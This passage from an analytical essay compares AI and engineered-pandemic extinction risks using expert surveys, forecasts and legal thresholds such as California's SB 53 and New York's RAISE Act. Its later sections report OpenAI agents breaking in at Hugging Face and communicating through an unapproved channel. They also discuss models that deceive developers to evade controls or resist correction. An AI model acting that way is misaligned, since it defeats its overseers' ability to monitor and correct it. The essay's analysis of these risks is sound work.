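The latest survey dates from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The median researcher put the chance that AI causes extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers answered at least 10% and 26% answered at least 25%.

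The 10% covers extinction "or a similarly severe loss of power". Many takeovers would leave most people alive, so the figure should be higher than the chance of extinction, but nobody can say how much of it involves everyone dying. Asked about the next thirty years, roughly 70% of researchers thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about dangerous groups using AI to obtain powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% thought so about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These shares don't measure how likely each outcome is, but their order matches the common view, with an AI-assisted pandemic in place of the frequent disaster.

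### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey round from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Most expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

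They thought a global catastrophe was far less likely. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article on the same survey, gives the forecast chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity. The table compares these forecasts with those from 2022.

| Deadline | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | AI experts, 2022 | AI experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
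| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 12% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate for the whole century has hardly changed, but their estimate for 2030 is ten times higher, even though much less time remains before that date. The experts' lower figures may not mean that any expert has become more optimistic, since the institute recruited a new panel. The two groups' estimates for 2100 now differ by a factor of about two, compared with almost six in 2022.

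The median expert considers a global catastrophe by 2050 about 3% as likely as an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster a little over 1% as likely. The AI disasters these forecasters think most likely would therefore not be total, despite AI's reputation for going wrong completely.

Experts' estimates depend heavily on how fast AI develops. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, the median is 10%, compared with 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. The institute also divided each person's estimate for AI by the same person's estimate for all causes, which avoids the problem with medians. By this measure, the median expert attributed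 67% of the risk of global catastrophe to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

The survey did not ask about extinction or separately about synthetic biology, so its results cannot replace the 2022 ratios. It also counts more biological risk as AI risk, because several forecasters named engineered pathogens as a way for AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Some said it was becoming hard to imagine a catastrophe that did not involve AI at all. If they are right, it will be even harder to tell from later surveys which technology is more dangerous.

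Some individuals have given more alarming estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The median expert on the institute's panel gave a fifth of that probability, over a longer period, to an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Hubinger works closely with the most advanced systems, which the panel's experts may not. He also chose a career in preventing AI catastrophes, which people who think them unlikely seldom do.

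### Who answers?

The same kind of selection affects every survey. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience for a talk at Harvard University on the danger from AI, asked beforehand, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% on average. AI researchers answering a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Most people who go to a talk about a danger are probably already worried about it.

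The people surveyed at the 2008 Oxford conference had also travelled there to discuss global catastrophes. The organisers of the 2022 tournament recruited experts partly through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the biology experts as typical of their field. AI Impacts recruited more broadly for its latest survey. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, but only 10% replied. The sample probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

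Some respondents also doubt the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the researchers asked about extinction without naming a mechanism or saying what the imagined AI could do. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that at least one survey should cover whether AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. The answers are reasonable evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but a respondent who has not pictured any mechanism can hardly distinguish a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance.

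Small differences in wording can also change the answers. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace and her co-authors report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Wording had a larger effect on dates. In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but full automation of all occupations to become possible only in 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and the authors do not know why the dates are 56 years apart.

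### Can anyone score a forecast of extinction?

Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. People making forecasts for 2100 get no such feedback during their careers, and nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction.

Even a century of waiting would tell us little about which estimates of a small probability were most accurate. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.01² = 0.0001, and one who gave it a 0.01% chance gets almost none. Their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but their penalties differ by only about 0.0001. Forecasting a 50% chance of rain on a day that stays dry brings a penalty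 of 0.25, about 2,500 times that difference.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a substitute called reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median answer. The result is available within days. Karger and his colleagues argue that if the teams cannot collude, the best strategy is to study the question carefully and give an honest best guess, since the other team will be doing the same.

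The tournament used a version of this method for its long-range questions. The fifth of AI experts who best predicted other people's answers put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3% and the chance of extinction at 0.24%. Their ratio of extinction to catastrophe was therefore 8%, compared with 25% for all AI experts. Among superforecasters the ratio fell from 18% to about 5%. If skill at predicting opinions goes with skill at predicting events, these lower figures deserve more weight. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters are also a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so they may already know one another's views. And if both teams share a mistake, each will predict the other's mistake and earn a good score.

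People may also be bad at using very small numbers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of unlikely events (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Someone who thinks extinction very improbable might write 1% or 0.01% and mean much the same thing, but that choice determines whether the conditional probabilities for biology and AI look similar or completely different.

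### Does a good record help?

The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reviews the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

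This is not a strong reason to prefer the experts' higher estimates of AI risk, mainly because the organisers found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The accurate forecasters included both optimists and pessimists, so the review gives little help in choosing between a 0.38% and a 3% chance of extinction. Both groups had also been too hopeful about climate technology, and they were about equally accurate over all the questions. Individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the existing trend.

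Underestimating the speed of AI also explains only part of the superforecasters' calm. After the tournament the organisers asked them to assume that cheap AI systems could replace all human labour by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, which was still below the 2% that the experts gave without the assumption. (These figures cover only the people who answered the later survey.)

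Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate, with rewards for good arguments, changed neither side's views much. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence for what they already believe when the risk of an embarrassing result is far enough away.

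The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. According to Karger, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, yet hardly converged. They found no event before 2030 likely to close more than about one percentage point of the gap.

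The worried group and the sceptics agreed about more than these numbers show. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When Karger and his colleagues extended the deadline to 1,000 years and included disasters that killed half of humanity and greatly reduced human wellbeing, the worried group gave a 40% chance of such an outcome and the sceptics 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI becomes dangerous, although a table that stops in 2100 makes it look like a dispute about whether it ever will.

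### What can past survival show?

Humanity's own history offers evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives a rough formula for the yearly chance of something that has not happened in n years:

P = 1 / (3n)

Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the formula puts the chance of extinction at about 1 in 600,000 per year, or 0.17% per thousand years. This is a fair argument against a high risk from asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people throughout that time.

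The formula does not work for new technologies. It gives 0.7% a year for genetic engineering, which is about fifty years old, and 17% a year for AI agents capable of unauthorised break-ins, which have a record of perhaps two years. These figures are high only because the records are short. They would be the same if both technologies were harmless, so they are not estimates of danger.

Even the long record has a further problem, which philosophers call an observer selection effect. If humans had died out, nobody would be here to look at the evidence, so anyone who looks will find that their species has survived. Suppose an intelligent species has a 99% chance of surviving to our stage on each of a thousand planets, and a 1% chance on each of another thousand. About 990 species in the first group and 10 in the second would survive, all with the same clean record. A survivor who knew about both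 groups could still conclude that its own planet was probably one of the safer ones. But if all planets were alike, and the survivors did not know whether the chance was 99% or 1%, it is much less clear that they could learn anything from a clean record.

Baum accepts that the effect makes simple estimates too low. He cites work by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who tried several corrections and found that they made little difference, though he does not assess this finding. His own objection is that we can learn little about a civilisation that depends on worldwide trade and electricity from 200,000 years of survival by small groups of hunters and farmers. Civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old, and the present kind is far younger. The long record is therefore weak evidence about collapse, even where it is good evidence about extinction.

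Selection causes the most trouble in estimating the conditional probability of extinction. Disasters that killed a tenth of humanity left plenty of people to record them, so historians can count them almost without bias. The plague of Justinian, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death may all have reached that level, if we ignore the five-year limit, and none ended in extinction. With n = 3, the same formula gives an 11% chance of extinction per disaster. But if one of them had ended in extinction, nobody would be alive to count it, so even this rough figure may be too low. Other species provide better evidence, because people would be here to record the extinction of a rat on Christmas Island whether such extinctions were common or rare.

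## Which probability should guide priorities and rules?

If synthetic biology is the likelier cause of a disaster and AI the likelier cause of extinction, which to worry about more depends on how much worse it is for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. Derek Parfit addressed this question by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, his view implies that the last 83 million deaths would be much worse than the first 8.2 billion.

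Parfit also guessed that most people would disagree with him. According to *Psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, 2018), he expected people to think about the individuals who suffer and die, nearly all of whom would already be victims of the war that kills 99% of people. This is a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, put a slightly altered version of the comparison to 2,507 people, made up of members of the British and American public and British students. The participants thought that human extinction needs to be prevented, but they did not find it uniquely bad. As Parfit had guessed, they did not see a bigger gap between near-extinction and extinction than between no catastrophe and near-extinction.

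But the answers changed with the question. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the species was an animal, when humans died out with less direct harm to anyone, or when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. Schubert and colleagues also found that people judge extinction uniquely bad if it means losing a utopian future. They conclude that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would therefore draw different conclusions from different surveys, and people who ignore the long-term future when nobody mentions it may still think it matters.

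### How much more should an extinction death count?

A simple way to express the disagreement is to multiply each death in an extinction by a weight, w. A w of 1 counts all deaths equally, and people who care about the lost future set w higher.

The weight w could be very high. Bostrom's 10^16 future lives come to more than a million for each person alive today, so someone who values future lives as much as present ones would set w above a million. A shorter future gives a much smaller w. If humanity got through this century but faced a 20% chance of extinction in each later one, it would last about five more centuries on average. At 10 billion new lives a century, that is 50 billion lives, or about six for every person now alive, and w would be about 7.

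Other people would keep w close to 1. On the view that morality concerns only what is good or bad for particular people, those who are never born have lost nothing. People who expect the future to be miserable also have little reason to give its loss extra weight. There is even a reason to set w slightly below 1, because a disaster that killed half of humanity would leave 4 billion people who might grieve and go hungry, while extinction would leave nobody to suffer in these ways. But Ord argues in *The Precipice* that the case for a higher weight can also rest on the past, since a generation that let humanity end would be throwing away everything its ancestors had built and passed on.

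### Where the order changes

The medians from the 2008 Oxford survey, which came from a small and self-selected group, show how much the weight matters. For an engineered pandemic, they were a 30% chance of at least a million deaths and a 10% chance of at least a billion, which leaves a 20% chance of a toll between the two. The table repeats this subtraction for each band and lists an assumed typical number of deaths.

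| Outcome | Assumed deaths | Engineered pandemic | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 1 billion dead | 10 million | 20% | 5% |
| More than 1 billion dead, with survivors | 2 billion | 8% | 0% |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 2% | 5% |

The expected number of deaths, in millions and with the weight included, is then

Engineered pandemic: 0.20 × 10 + 0.08 × 2,000 + 0.02 × 8,000w = 162 + 160w

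AI: 0.05 × 10 + 0 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 8,000w = 0.5 + 400w

The two are equal when w is about 0.67. AI therefore ranks higher even if all deaths count equally, with about 400 million expected deaths against 322 million for the pandemic. The pandemic's much greater chance of killing a million people barely affects the ranking, because the lowest band contributes only 2 million of the pandemic's expected deaths.

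By the superforecasters' medians from 2022, AI is more likely than engineered pathogens to cause both a global catastrophe and extinction, so no weight can change their order. Nuclear war is a closer rival. The superforecasters gave it a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, compared with 2.13% and 0.38% for AI. If a catastrophe short of extinction kills 1.6 billion people, the expected deaths in millions are

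Nuclear war: 0.03926 × 1,600 + 0.00074 × 8,000w ≈ 62.8 + 5.9w

AI: 0.0175 × 1,600 + 0.0038 × 8,000w = 28 + 30.4w

Nuclear war ranks above AI until w reaches about 1.4. The next table shows how many times larger the AI risk is at different weights.

| Weight on an extinction death | AI ÷ engineered pandemic, 2008 | AI ÷ nuclear war, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
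| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 5.1 |

Changing w, the weight given to extinction, affects the comparison of these risks most when w is low. People who set w at 100 would rank the risks in the same order, and by nearly the same margin, as people who set it at a million, despite having very different views of the future. The philosophical disagreement matters most between people who count all deaths equally and people who give extinction a few times the weight.

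Medians only approximate such bands, and AI gets 0% in the middle band only because its medians for a billion deaths and for extinction happened to be the same. The order also depends on the assumed death tolls. If the middle band in the 2008 table averaged 3 billion deaths instead of 2 billion, AI and the engineered pandemic would tie at a weight of 1. If the typical catastrophe in the 2022 comparison killed 1 billion people instead of 1.6 billion, AI would overtake nuclear war at a weight of 0.9. Both comparisons are therefore too close to call with equal weights. At a weight of 10, the assumed tolls no longer affect the order, but it depends almost entirely on the extinction estimates, which are the ones nobody can check.

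Weighting outcomes by deaths also omits the harm of an AI takeover that leaves people alive. Anyone who regards a permanent loss of control as nearly as bad as extinction would need to add it separately, which would raise AI's place in both comparisons.

### Is ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough?

A government can justify a lot of prevention without settling the value of w. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the usual benefits to a government's own citizens, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They reject the argument from humanity's long-term future as a basis for policy because it implies that governments should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive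 now, which a democratic government cannot accept.

Even the superforecasters' low figures for engineered pathogens, 0.8% for a global catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction, support this. If the catastrophes that leave survivors kill a fifth of the population, an average person's chance of dying in one of these events by 2100 is

0.79% × 20% + 0.01% ≈ 0.17%

In a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, that comes to about 570,000 expected deaths. If the government values each prevented death at $10 million, a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth about $570 billion. Governments usually discount later benefits, and at 3% a year, a death prevented in fifty years counts for a little under a quarter of one prevented today. Even that fraction of $570 billion would justify a very large programme.

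About 94% of those expected deaths come from catastrophes that leave survivors. For biology, this kind of analysis therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of a global catastrophe. The chance that such a catastrophe causes extinction could be several times higher or lower without changing the result much. For AI, slightly more than half of the expected deaths in the same forecasters' figures come from extinction, so both probabilities matter.

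Measures that help only in the very worst case do poorly in cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a refuge would keep 10,000 people alive through a pandemic that killed everyone else. If the chance of such a pandemic is 0.01%, the refuge saves one expected life, worth $10 million, which would hardly cover the cost of building it. Someone who cares about humanity's future might still consider it the best purchase the government could make. Shulman and Thornley would allow some spending on such measures, because they would also let governments spend what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. That amount is uncertain, because people's answers depend strongly on whether somebody has reminded them of the future.

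Cost-benefit tests also have more influence on officials, who have to apply them, than on voters. A politician who wants to fund a refuge may do better with a plain appeal to protect people's descendants.

### What can money and experience change?

The larger risk is not always the better place to spend money, because some risks are harder to reduce. On the 2008 figures, with all deaths counted equally, AI accounts for 400 million expected deaths and engineered pandemics for 322 million. If a billion dollars could remove 1% of the pandemic risk but only 0.5% of the AI risk, it would prevent 3.2 million expected deaths if spent on biology and 2 million if spent on AI. Biology would be the better choice until the weight w reached about 4. If the percentage removed were more than two and a half times as high for biology as for AI, biology would be the better choice at every weight.

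No one has measured how much risk a given amount of money removes in either field. The same money may reduce risk more in biology, because engineers already know how to make respirators, air filters and better systems for detecting outbreaks, while nobody knows how to ensure that a superintelligence has safe goals. But a field with few proven methods may have more cheap discoveries left to make.

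People can also learn from disasters they survive. On the 2008 medians, an engineered pandemic that killed at least a million people would have a 93% chance of leaving survivors, who could then improve their defences before the next one. For a disaster of that scale caused by superintelligent AI, the chance is only 50%. When the first large disaster may well kill everyone, people have to work on prevention before one happens. This is a reason to act earlier on AI than its record of harm alone would justify.

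Some AI incidents have served as warnings without killing anyone. In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened monitoring during development, introduced safeguards earlier and put more computing power into understanding how its systems reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI insisted that these measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, but it seems to have learned something from small failures. Those lessons may not apply to a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction.

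### Which level of harm do the rules use?

Legislators have mostly avoided these questions by choosing a low level of harm and asking companies to guard against anything above it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Since 1 January 2026, it has required leading developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

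California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis.

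The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same numbers. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. California's law covers the same three kinds of conduct, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

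OpenAI has a higher threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI chose this high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, included existential risk in its definition of catastrophic risk, but the current definition does not mention it. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but in November it was still using the existing top rating, "Critical", for a new cybersecurity model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

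The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is the only one of these rules that distinguishes extinction from lesser disasters. In Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, it defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and it defines global catastrophic risk separately.

| Rule | Term | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
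| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or setback to human civilisation at the global scale |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Existential risk | Human extinction |

A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would kill more than 16 million times as many people as the states' threshold of 50, so "catastrophic" means something very different in these laws than in the forecasts. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and a reader who applied the legal definition to that forecast would badly misunderstand it.

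The federal act has the widest scope, since it lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies as examples, but it requires the least. The Secretary of Homeland Security must coordinate an assessment and report to Congress, first by December 2023 and then every ten years, so the next required report on AI would be due in 2033.

### What does a low threshold catch, and what does it miss?

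Any sudden event that kills everyone also kills more than 50 people, so a company that looked for every foreseeable risk above the threshold would also have to consider extinction. A low threshold also makes companies report failures while they are still small enough to learn from. If the laws applied only to global catastrophes, companies might go decades without an incident to report.

A single threshold doesn't distinguish between disasters above it. One AI model might have a 1% chance of causing an accident that killed 60 people, and another a 0.01% chance of killing everyone. The first is a hundred times more likely to cross the threshold, but its expected toll is less than one death, compared with 830,000 for the second. A company that ranked its models by their chance of crossing the threshold would prioritize the wrong one. OpenAI's higher threshold reduces this problem but doesn't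 remove it, because a disaster that killed 5,000 people and one that killed 5 billion would both count as severe harm.

Both state laws might exclude a very unlikely extinction, because they cover only risks that are "foreseeable and material". New York's definitions do not include a probability at which a risk becomes material, and a company's lawyers could reasonably regard 0.01% as immaterial. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. It covers a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The last test suits existential risk, but a danger has to pass all five, and people may be unable to measure a slow loss of human influence until it is too late to reverse.

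New York's single-incident rule also excludes slow decline, since no single incident would cause the damage. A sudden takeover that injured nobody might fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk as well, unless people lost more than a billion dollars' worth of property. Evading control does not by itself meet that definition.

New York partly closes this gap through its reporting rules. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer will have to report it within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. Large developers must also assess the danger from models they use only inside the company, where a takeover might well begin, and normally send the state a summary every three months. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer counts as large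 only if its yearly revenue is above $500 million, so a first fine could not exceed 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

These rules might not have applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face, the largest known example of loss of control. It caused no deaths or injuries. New York's law is aimed at loss of control, but it would have required a report only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to subvert its controls, and only if the test was not designed to elicit that behaviour. The agents communicated through an unapproved channel, but it is unclear whether this amounts to deception.

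The two state laws cover synthetic biology only when an AI model helps. New York's law also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in a similar form. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with only the internet completed the central tasks about as often as those who also had AI, so this exception could cover much of the help that beginners get from a model. The exception would matter less for a skilled team designing something new. Anthropic's thresholds address that difference more directly, because they separate known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2) instead of counting deaths.

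OpenAI has also proposed a rule for loss of control that does not depend on a death toll. In November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The first threshold would give priority to people's ability to monitor what a model is doing. A rule like this would take effect before anyone was hurt, which is necessary because a permanent loss cannot be reversed afterwards. The proposed measure is less convincing. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity may roughly indicate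 how capable a model is, but not whether it would give back control if people asked.
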